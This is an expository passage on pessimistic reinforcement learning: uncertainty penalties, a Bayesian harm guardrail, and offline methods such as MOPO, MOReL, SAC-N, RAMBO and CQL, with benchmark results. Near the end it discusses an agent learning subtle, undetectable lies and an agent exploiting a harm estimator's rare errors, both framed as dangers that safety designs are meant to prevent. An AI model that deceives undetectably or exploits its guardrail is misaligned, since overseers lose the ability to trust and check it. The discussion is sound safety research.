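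The method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. Suppose it already has a cautious value $\hat V_{h+1}$ for every state at step h + 1. Taking action a in state s at step h is then worth the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state s′:

$$(\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s')\right]$$

The letter $\mathbb{B}$ stands for Richard Bellman, who introduced this kind of calculation. The learner doesn't know the true expectation, so it uses an estimate from the data, $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h$, and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$:

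$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = (\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

It also raises negative scores to 0 and caps each score at the maximum total reward possible in the remaining steps. Its policy takes the highest-scoring action in each state.

Jin and colleagues call the penalty a valid *uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the collection of the data,

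$$\left|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\right| \le \Gamma_h(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s, a \text{ and } h$$

Whenever these inequalities hold, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by a limited amount:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the states and actions that the best policy visits, so uncertainty about the alternatives doesn't affect the bound, as in the earlier example of the twenty feeds. When there are few enough states and actions to count visits to each pair, the penalty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the count. Four times as many records of the best feeding schedule would halve the bound, while more records of bad schedules would leave it unchanged. The learner doesn't have to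 know in advance which schedule is best. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

The proof tracks the error

$$\iota_h(s,a) = (\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

which is positive where the learner's score is too low and negative where it is too high. The shortfall splits exactly into three parts:

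$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] + (\text{a term that is never positive})$$

The last term can't be positive because the learner always takes the action with the highest score. If the penalty is valid, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ everywhere. The first sum then can't increase the shortfall, and the second gives the bound.

With an invalid penalty, the proof fails at the first sum. If the estimate for an action exceeds the truth by more than Γ, ι is negative and the first sum can increase the shortfall. That sum follows the path of the learned policy, which favors actions with high estimates and therefore overestimated ones. Jin and colleagues call the term "spurious correlation" because the policy and the errors come from the same data. If the policy were independent of the data and the estimates were unbiased, the term would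 average zero.

The thousand-action example is the case H = 1, if we ignore the limits on scores. With halved uncertainties, the chosen action has a score of 1.49 and a true value of 0, so the first part is 1.49. The second part is 0.5 − 0.325 = 0.175, and the third is 0.325 − 1.49 = −1.165. They add up to 0.5, the agent's loss from not choosing the tested action. Someone applying the theorem with the halved penalties would have expected a loss of at most 2 × 0.175 = 0.35.

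### What the estimates have to get right

The bounds must hold at once for every action the agent might pick. For one action with a normally distributed error, subtracting 1.64 standard deviations gives a lower bound that holds 95% of the time. For a thousand independent bounds to hold together 95% of the time, the multiplier must be about 3.9, and for a million about 5.3. In pessimistic value iteration, $\hat V_{h+1}$ comes from the same data as the estimate that uses it, so the penalty must also cover every value function that the data might have produced. Jin and colleagues show that using a separate part of the data for each step removes this dependence. In the linear case, the penalty's scale factor then grows with the square root of the number of features instead of the number itself, although each step has less data to learn from.

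The penalty must also measure epistemic uncertainty, not aleatoric uncertainty. The feed in the earlier example gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, at random. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 however many trials are recorded, so an agent that subtracts two standard deviations of the *reward* will always rate the feed at 0.3. After a hundred trials, the standard deviation of the *average* is only 0.03, and subtracting two of these gives a rating of 0.84. Noisier rewards take more trials to average out, but the effect of the noise on this second rating fades as data accumulates.

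A single predicted probability cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with two identical images, for each of which a network gives two labels equal probability. If the image itself is ambiguous, the two copies' labels are independent, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. If the network is unsure only because it lacks data, the labels must match, and the two matching combinations each have probability 1/2. Conventional networks predict each label separately, so their output is the same in both cases.

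The "for all s, a and h" in the definition of a valid penalty includes situations far from the data. In ordinary supervised learning, we can check a model's accuracy by testing it on examples held out from training. Jiang and Xie point out that this check doesn't carry over directly to a learned policy, because the learned policy generally acts differently from the one that collected the data. An evaluator can correct for the difference by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy was more likely than the old one to produce. But if the new policy is up to C times as likely as the old one to take some action, the number of episodes needed can grow like $C^H$. For example, if the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, only about one episode in a billion will match a given 30-step plan.

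Methods that share information between similar states need far less data, but they rely on assumptions about how the states are related. Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying bounds for linear problems to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. The penalty must also cover errors in the estimated reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) applies pessimistic value iteration to rewards learned from people's choices, and finds that a valid penalty is harder to design because errors in the learned rewards carry over into the planning.

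An agent making a long plan needs to know whether its errors will occur together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. In one, each toss independently has a 1/3 chance of landing tails. In the other, there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both beliefs give the same forecast for any single toss, but the probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first and 1 in 3 under the second.

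Suppose an agent plans for 25 days, and its error in predicting each day's reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 0.5. If they all come from one mistake about the feed, the total has a standard deviation of 2.5, and an agent that wrongly assumes independence will subtract only a fifth of the penalty it should. Pessimistic value iteration avoids this by subtracting a full penalty at every step, as if all the errors were in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the total penalty is much larger than necessary. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that methods of similar quality on single predictions differed clearly when predicting sets of ten jointly, and that the methods with better joint predictions also made better decisions.

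Accuracy in the tails is harder to check. Wen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising an expected reward between 0 and 1 loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where d is the expected KL divergence of its joint predictions from the ideal Bayesian ones. A pessimistic agent has no such guarantee. If a dangerous world-model should have a posterior probability of 0.001 but the agent gives it 0.00001, the KL divergence is only about 0.0036, so the reward-maximising agent loses at most 0.085. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9995 would include the dangerous model at its correct probability, but the error makes it leave the model out.

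Testing can't easily reveal such errors. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, the threshold in the earlier example of an agent that avoids unprecedented events, would take about 600,000 trials without a failure.

### False confidence and paralysis

Errors in the two directions have different costs. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* proves this for any choice that relies on an estimate $\hat f$ of a true value f. If x* is the best option and $\hat x$ is the one with the highest estimate, then

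$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \min_x\left(\left[f(x^*)-f(x)\right]+\left[f(x)-\hat f(x)\right]\right)+\max_x\left(\hat f(x)-f(x)\right)$$

(For infinitely many options, the minimum and maximum become limits.) The minimum is small if at least one good option is not seriously underestimated, but the maximum is small only if *no* option is greatly overestimated. A single large overestimate can therefore lead to a bad decision, and because most real tasks have far more bad policies than good ones, an overestimated policy is likely to be bad.

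The same paper considers an agent that subtracts only a fraction λ of a valid uncertainty. The limit on its shortfall includes 1 − λ times the uncertainty of the least understood policy. An estimator that reports half the true uncertainty has the same effect as λ = 1/2, so the agent's guarantee depends on policies it knows almost nothing about. At λ = 1 this term disappears, but the uncertainty of near-best policies counts twice. According to the paper, the best λ generally lies between 0 and 1, so some underestimation may do no harm on average, although it weakens the protection against the worst case.

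Overestimated uncertainty leads to inaction. In the thousand-action example, if all the accurate uncertainties were doubled, the tested action would still rank first, scoring −0.2 against about −3.8 for the best untested one. But if the agent could also do nothing, for a guaranteed value of 0, it would choose that and forgo the tested action's 0.5. If it could call a mentor instead, it might keep calling long after it had learned enough to act.

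Even a mathematically valid penalty can be this excessive. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two penalties for an action with n recorded trials. One assumes the widest possible spread of returns and is proportional to $H/\sqrt{n}$, while the other uses the spread seen in the data. With H = 20 and n = 100, and leaving aside constants, the first penalty is 2. If the actual returns have a standard deviation of 1, the second is 0.1. An action that is better than its rivals by 1 could easily be rejected under the first penalty and chosen under the second. But the second penalty can be this small only because it relies on the spread of returns, which must also be estimated from the data.

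### A bound on the probability of harm

A separate program can also supply the pessimism by checking the agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world, each of which gives its own probability of harm.

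The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It treats a theory as plausible if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory}) \le \max_{i\,\in\,\text{plausible set}} P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

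at every step and for every proposed action. As with the bound on unprecedented events, the proof uses the fact that the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior.

The theorem covers changing conditions, and the guardrail can learn from data that an agent's own choices have shaped. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. With enough data, that theory's harm probability is an upper bound on the true one, but the proof doesn't specify how much data is enough. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for changing conditions, which divides the highest such product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this multiplies the product by 2,000, so the bound will often exceed 1 and be uninformative.

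All these results assume realizability, as do the results for the ideal agent. To set α, the designers also need a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. The posterior must be accurate enough for the agent to determine whether theories with weights near α belong in the set. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

The experiment tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden list determines which features add to its average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, and each observed reward is evidence about which list is correct. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the game "explodes" and the episode ends. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes also end after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects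 every action.

Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the harm probability over the posterior, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. For the theorem to hold with 95% probability in this game, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end. The game had a correct prior and few enough theories to calculate the posterior exactly. Choosing α would probably be even harder with a learned posterior.

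In a separate test without rejections or explosions, the average hid the important errors. For large α, the estimates exceeded the true harm probability more often than the theorem required, but this high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low.

Explosions were still common with a guardrail that used the true theory, because its rejection threshold was too lenient. It allowed actions with a harm probability of up to 0.1, and a risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

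Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for a learned harm estimator's errors and how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit them. If the estimator wrongly clears one harmful action in a million, random proposals will seldom include that action, but an agent that searches millions of actions for a high reward may well find it.

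## How are pessimistic agents built in practice?

Most working pessimistic agents learn offline, from a fixed set of records. They replace an infinite list of world-models with a few neural networks, or with one network whose training rule keeps its estimates low. Researchers published the main designs between 2020 and 2022, and the designs of 2026 are mostly adaptations of them. One team tried to approximate Cohen and Hutter's agent directly, including its mentor.

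### Acting on a low quantile

In 2021, Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke tried to turn the ideal agent into a program, with Cohen as their adviser. Their method, DistQL, keeps a probability distribution for each state and action instead of world-models. The distribution is over the *Q-value*, the value of taking that action and then following the policy, and its spread represents epistemic uncertainty. The agent scores each action by a low quantile i of its distribution. At i = 0.05, for example, the Q-value has a 5% chance of falling below the score.

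Suppose the agent starts by treating every Q-value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An untried action then scores 0.05. An action that succeeded in thirty of the mentor's fifty attempts scores about 0.48, so the agent prefers it. An untried step off a cliff keeps its low score, so the agent avoids it without having to fall first.

In the greenhouse with models A and B, the i-quantile for the new feed is 0 whenever B has a probability of at least i. The level i therefore has the same role as 1 − β and must be just as small. In the earlier example, the agent needed a 1 − β of about one in 200,000 to avoid unprecedented events.

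The team tested DistQL in a small grid with random rewards and movements. Cliffs surrounded the grid, and an agent that stepped over one received a reward of 0 forever. The agent gradually stopped asking its mentor for help, earned more than the mentor and never fell. These results reproduce all three properties of the ideal agent, though the mentor was easy to beat because it moved at random within the safe area.

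A grid is also small enough for a table with one distribution for every state and action. A table can't list every state of a greenhouse with continuous temperatures, so a network would have to supply distributions for states the agent had never visited. The team planned to use gated linear networks, a type of neural network, to balance a pole on a cart without ever dropping it, but didn't finish that part. *Pessimistic Agents*, the team's code repository (j-bernardi), lists the table version as done and the deep-learning version for continuous states as work in progress. A faithful version with explicit Bayesian world-models has a finished environment but no finished agent, and is on hold. An attempt to add pessimism to a standard deep Q-network is also on hold.

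### Penalising unreliable predictions

A greenhouse program can rehearse in simulation if it first learns to predict how the greenhouse responds. The danger is that its policy will exploit the simulator's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by subtracting a penalty wherever the predictions are uncertain. The method has four steps:

1. Train several networks on the records. Each predicts the next state and reward, and gives a standard deviation for its prediction.
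2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy act in the simulation for a few steps.
3. Subtract a penalty from every simulated reward.
4. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using recorded and simulated steps together, then return to step 2.

The penalised reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, u measures the uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty.

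The theory behind this starts from the fact that a policy's simulated return differs from its true return by exactly γ times the discounted sum of the simulator's one-step mistakes along the simulated path. Each mistake is the amount by which the simulator overstates the expected value of the next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so each mistake is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the *total variation distance* between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

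Suppose u is at least this distance for every state and action, and λ = γ/(1 − γ). The penalised return is then a lower bound on the true return V, and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \max_{\pi}\left[V(\pi) - 2\lambda\,U(\pi)\right]$$

where U(π) is the discounted sum of u along the policy's simulated path. For the policy that produced the records, U should be small, because the networks learned from that policy's data. The learned policy should therefore do about as well or better. This corresponds to the ideal agent's guarantee of matching its mentor.

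With γ = 0.99, the λ in this theorem is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for one step. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ and take u to be the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. They say this estimate lacks theoretical guarantees but was accurate enough for good performance.

MOPO trains several networks, but this u depends on the standard deviations they predict, not on how much they disagree. Suppose five networks predict that opening a vent will bring the greenhouse to 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 degrees, each with a standard deviation of half a degree. The penalty depends only on the half degree, even though the predictions span eight degrees. The penalty also persists for a well-understood action with variable results, however many records there are. Yu and colleagues intended u to capture both epistemic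 and aleatoric uncertainty, but it captures epistemic uncertainty only if the networks predict large standard deviations wherever they lack data.

MOPO was tested on D4RL, a collection of datasets that includes recordings of simulated running robots. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. In 2020, MOPO beat the methods it was compared with on all three datasets recorded during a policy's training. But on a dataset that mixed expert and mediocre runs of a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 24, while the same method without the uncertainty penalty scored 56 and a program that copied the recorded actions scored 112.

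MOPO did better when the task required something new. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the rewards so that the learner had to make it jump. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode under the new rewards. In a similar task, a four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. So a pessimistic agent can sometimes do better than anything in its records, provided its networks predict well enough in situations the records don't cover.

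Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a stricter rule. They train four networks and measure how far apart the most distant two predictions are:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\ \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

If the gap exceeds a threshold, the simulator treats the action as unknown and moves the agent to a state called HALT. The agent can never leave this state and receives a reward of −κ at every step, for some large κ. In the vent example, the gap is eight degrees, so with a threshold of five, opening the vent would send the agent to HALT.

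HALT works much like the twin in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, in which all reward stops once an event happens. But the ideal agent considers a twin for every simple enough event, while MOReL inserts HALT only where its four networks disagree. If all four make the same mistake, MOReL treats the action as known. MOReL also ends a run after one step into an unknown region, whereas a penalty like MOPO's lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

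Kidambi and colleagues prove that the value of a policy in this pessimistic simulator is close to a lower bound on its true value. The allowance for error is large, though. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, and every action marked as known has predictions within a total variation distance α of the truth. If the simulator also starts from the right distribution of states, a policy's simulated value can exceed its true value by at most

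$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

With α = 0.01, the guarantee is only that the simulated value exceeds the true one by at most 198. Since all values lie between −100 and 100, this rules out almost nothing. The guarantee becomes useful at α = 0.0001, where the excess is at most about 2. In the experiments, the excess was much smaller than the theory allows and was never substantial.

A second result is that, with plenty of data and good planning, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most 200 times the average of $\gamma^T$, where T is the step at which the best policy first enters an unknown region. This limit is about 73 if that happens at step 100, and below 0.01 if it happens at step 1,000.

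In the main experiments, MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, and the next best method did in 5. Planning in the learned model without HALT worked at first but often got worse after a few hundred updates, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors. MOReL's score also depended on which policy collected the data. For the hopping robot, it scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with the same amount of data from a random one.

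Both ideas remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a penalty like MOPO's to train policies for real robots, with an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs wherever its model seems unreliable, and shows that this amounts to planning in a simulator like MOReL's. Its final state gives a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one, so it deters the agent only if the agent could expect more than 0 by continuing.

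HALT exists only in the simulation. If the real greenhouse reaches a state that the simulator would have marked as unknown, the policy still outputs an action. The ideal agent could ask its mentor at that point.

### The lowest of many estimates

An agent can also learn Q-values directly from the records, without a simulator. Suppose a record shows that action a in state s gave a reward r and led to state s′. To estimate the Q-value of a, the agent also needs the Q-value of the action a′ that its policy would take next. The records may not contain a′. If the network overestimates the value of a′, it will overestimate the value of a too, and no new trial will correct the error.

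An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train N value networks and move every network's estimate towards a target based on the lowest one:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a')$$

The policy then learns to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high, with a small bonus for varying its actions. This method, SAC-N, modifies the soft actor-critic algorithm. Programmers already used the lower of two networks' estimates to reduce overestimation when learning by trial and error. An and colleagues were surprised to find that using more networks was enough to beat the best previous offline method by a large margin on several tasks.

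To see why, suppose the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The expected minimum is then approximately

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The lowest estimate is therefore a lower confidence bound, and N determines how many standard deviations the agent subtracts. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse. The formula gives multipliers of 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for fifty and 3.0 for five hundred.

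Because the multiplier grows so slowly, strong pessimism needs many networks. An and colleagues needed 200 to 500 for the hopping tasks, including 500 for one dataset. The lowest of 500 draws represents roughly the worst 0.12% of the distribution. Under the same formula, reaching the one-in-200,000 level of the earlier safety example would take more than 120,000 independent networks.

According to An and colleagues, SAC-N needs so many networks because they closely resemble one another. Suppose the records contain only a dose of five grams of feed, and two networks both estimate its value at 0.6. If both also predict that value rises by 0.1 per extra gram, both estimate 0.7 for six grams, and taking the minimum applies no penalty to this untried dose. If one predicts a rise of 0.1 and the other a fall of 0.1, the minimum at six grams is 0.5.

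Their second method, EDAC, therefore adds a term to the training loss that makes the networks' slopes differ more. For slopes scaled to length 1, the total variance is $1 - \lVert \bar g\rVert^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average slope, so shortening the average increases the variance. EDAC needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopping tasks, about a tenth as many as SAC-N, and had the best scores of its time on most of the D4RL tasks tested.

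EDAC's estimates are harder to interpret as beliefs, however. The designers choose how strongly to push the slopes apart, so the disagreement over six grams depends on that setting as well as the evidence. The disagreement may still be a good penalty for moving away from the data, but it gives no reason to think that the fraction of networks predicting disaster is close to the probability of disaster.

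More recent work has looked for versions that need less computation. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from SAC-N and notes that it often needs a large ensemble. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nguyen, Luu and colleagues let all ensemble members share one main network. In each layer, a member has only two lists of numbers of its own, which adjust the shared weights. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so each member's two lists of 256 numbers add less than 1%. The agent still acts on the lowest of the members' estimates.

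*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses only two value networks, which most such programs already have. The lower bound is the mean of the two estimates minus half the difference between them, which equals the lower estimate. During training, the method shifts the policy's proposed action slightly in the direction that raises this bound most, then uses the ordinary value of the shifted action, rather than the bound, as the target. If two doses look about equally good but the networks' estimates are closer together for the smaller one, the action shifts toward the smaller dose. The shift shrinks to zero as training proceeds.

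Zhang and colleagues added this step to two existing methods. Across 17 D4RL tasks, it raised one method's total score from 851 to 1,254 and the other's from 1,339 to 1,429. It also made value estimates more accurate: on one running task, the average error fell from 133 to 17. On seven tasks designed to resemble real applications, the total rose by only 4%, and the score for recovering a rocket fell from 80 to 76.

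### Training an adversary

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, came closer to Cohen and Hutter's decision rule. Their agent looks for the policy

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}_D} V^{\pi}_{\hat T}, \qquad \mathcal{M}_D = \left\{\hat T : \mathbb{E}_D\left[\text{TV}(\hat T_{\text{fit}}, \hat T)^2\right] \le \epsilon\right\}$$

Here $\hat T_{\text{fit}}$ is the world-model that best fits the records, TV is the total variation distance, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over the recorded situations. A model is plausible if its predictions are close to those of the best fit wherever there are records, whatever it predicts elsewhere. Unlike MOPO and MOReL, which lower the reward, this method changes the predicted consequences.

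The plausible set is too large to list, so RAMBO trains a single network to act as an adversary. The program alternates between improving the policy in the simulated world and changing the simulated world to lower the policy's value. It changes the network's parameters φ in the direction opposite to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)\nabla_{\phi}\log \hat T_{\phi}(s',r \mid s,a)\right]$$

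The first bracket is positive if a simulated outcome is better than expected and negative if it is worse, so moving against the gradient makes bad outcomes more likely. The network must also keep predicting the recorded outcomes accurately. In the greenhouse, it would still have to predict 0.6 for the usual feed, but it could learn to predict that an unrecorded feed kills the plants.

Rigter and colleagues chose this approach because uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable. They draw on earlier theory, which guarantees that, with high probability, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value and the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that encounters only situations covered by the records. Both guarantees assume realizability and require the program to find the worst model, which a step-by-step search may fail to do. In 2022, RAMBO outperformed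 the best existing methods on D4RL, and tests showed that adversarial training was crucial to its performance.

The problem of generalisation remains even without an explicit uncertainty estimate. If the network treats the new feed much like the old one, it may be unable to predict death from the new feed without also predicting it from the old one, which would contradict the records. The adversary can then represent only mild dangers. The constraint also applies only on average, so with ε = 0.001 the adversary could completely change the outcome of one recorded transition in a thousand. It might therefore make the agent afraid of something that the records show to be safe.

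Cohen's forum post *Safety cases for Pessimism* argues more broadly for this kind of design. The version in the post uses the kind of adversary that Cohen suggested for approximating the ideal agent, and trains the agent inside the adversary's world-model, which Cohen calls "Adversaryland". Giving the adversary more freedom to depart from the best fit to the data makes the agent more pessimistic.

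Cohen's main example is lying. Suppose every lie in the training data led to very low reward. The most probable world-model might predict punishment only for lies that people can detect, and an agent that trusted this model would learn to tell subtle lies. But a simple model in which every lie is punished also fits the data, and the adversary will choose it because it predicts less reward. The agent then learns to expect low reward from any lie. The same reasoning applies to tampering with feedback, as in Cohen's keyboard example.

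Cohen says this "changes the game" for the problem that policies often fail in situations unlike their training data. In Adversaryland, the agent can try a new action any number of times, including lies nobody has ever told, and learn from the simulated punishment, so novel actions are no longer out-of-distribution for the policy.

This is right about the policy, but the world-model has the same problem. The adversary has no real data about the new action either, so its predictions about that action are out-of-distribution. If the adversary fails to find the model in which the action is disastrous, the agent will practise the action in simulation and become confident in it. After a truly new action, the real world may also look unlike anything in Adversaryland. The post contains no experiments. It cites the proofs for the ideal agent, but they assume a complete search over the plausible models.

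The post also applies pessimism to a well-known puzzle about getting an AI system to report what it has learned. A camera monitors a diamond, but a thief might fool anyone watching the video. Networks trained on human judgements might learn to report whether the diamond is there, or only whether a person watching would think so. Cohen suggests training many such networks and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. This works if at least one has learned to report the truth, but one faulty network is enough to cause a false alarm.

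If the adversary can find a plausible bad ending for every action, the agent can't act. Cohen recommends using more training data, including data from a mentor, and being pessimistic only about chosen questions. With a dataset of truths and lies, for example, an agent could assume the worst about whether it is lying, but use the ordinary average for whether God dislikes people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would avoid much pointless caution, but someone would have to choose the questions and collect examples for each, and one of the original attractions of pessimism was that designers didn't have to list the dangers. Cohen replies to the general worry that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would at least fail harmlessly.

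### Lowering values without measuring uncertainty

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a simpler method, known as CQL. It has no ensemble, adversary or estimate of uncertainty. The program trains a value network in the usual way, but minimises

$$\text{usual error} + c\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

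where c is a positive constant. The first average is over actions that a policy favouring high Q-values would choose, and the second is over recorded actions. Training therefore lowers the values of actions that look attractive and raises the values of those in the records. The aim is for the resulting values to be lower bounds on the true ones.

A one-step example shows how this differs from a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the usual error is the average squared difference between Q and a target y, and a table holds a separate value for each action. If an action makes up a share q of the records and the policy picks it with probability p, the minimum is at

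$$Q = y - \frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{p}{q} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the new feed has a target of 0.9 and makes up 1% of the records, and the old feed has a target of 0.6 and makes up the rest. If the policy picks each half the time and c = 0.02, the new feed's value falls to 0.41 and the old feed's rises slightly to 0.605. These values are the same whether the 1% represents three trials or three thousand, unless the designer changes c. In Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration, by contrast, the penalty shrinks as trials accumulate. CQL's penalty on the new feed also falls if the policy picks that feed less often (a lower p). The rule keeps the policy close to the choices in the records but doesn't forbid any action.

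This is the basis of a common criticism. An and colleagues object that such methods discourage unrecorded actions without considering whether they are good or bad, even when the networks could predict their values with confidence. Still, the method performed well. Kidambi and colleagues put CQL beside the two simulator-based methods in 2020, using the scores that each method's own paper reported. These are the results for the hopping robot, and the average over all twelve datasets:

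| Records used | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 11.7 | 53.6 | 10.8 |
| Partly trained policy | 28.0 | 95.4 | 86.6 |
| Training history of that policy | 67.5 | 93.6 | 48.6 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.0 |
| Average, all twelve datasets | 36.6 | 64.4 | 54.9 |

CQL beat MOPO on average without estimating uncertainty. The two methods differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that MOPO's estimates were useless.

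Within a year of MOPO, three of its creators, Tianhe Yu, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, helped design a replacement that doesn't estimate uncertainty. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, said that estimating uncertainty with deep networks can be "difficult and unreliable". In their experiments, the estimates were inaccurate and led to poor performance in some settings. COMBO keeps MOPO's simulated runs. Instead of penalizing rewards, it adjusts values much as CQL does, lowering them for simulated states and actions that the records don't support. Its designers prove that, under certain conditions, the new policy improves on the one that produced the data.

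Methods of this kind can be too cautious. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this problem by changing CQL's target, which usually combines one recorded reward with an estimate of all later rewards. The new target also includes later rewards from the same recorded run, so it depends less on estimates for actions that nobody took. This draws the values towards those of the policy that produced the records. Kim and Oh prove that the resulting policy performs at least as well as that policy and close to the best one. On D4RL, their method consistently outperformed methods that use only one recorded reward at a time.

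### What the working agents leave out

In the offline designs, the records replace the mentor's demonstrations, but no mentor takes over when the agent is unsure. The agent can learn to stay near familiar situations, but if an accident or a change in the weather puts it in an unfamiliar one, it can't ask for help. DistQL keeps the mentor, but has so far worked only in a finite grid.

All of these designs also replace the full history with a current state. This is reasonable for a simulated robot, whose joint positions and speeds largely determine what happens next. It would be less reasonable for a greenhouse in which leaf mould follows two damp nights. A model given only tonight's humidity can't learn that pattern, and none of the plausible alternative models would contain it either. A designer can add last night's humidity to the state, but only if they know it matters.

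The remaining guarantees are about expected reward, so a policy guaranteed to earn within 1% of the best possible return could still have a 1% chance of losing everything on the first day. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem instead limits the probability that the agent ever causes a given unprecedented event. Benchmark scores are also averages, so they don't distinguish a robot that always runs fairly well from one that usually runs very well but sometimes falls. Of the tests described here, only the one on a grid with cliffs checked whether the agent ever did something irreversible.

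## Do better uncertainty estimates make these agents better?

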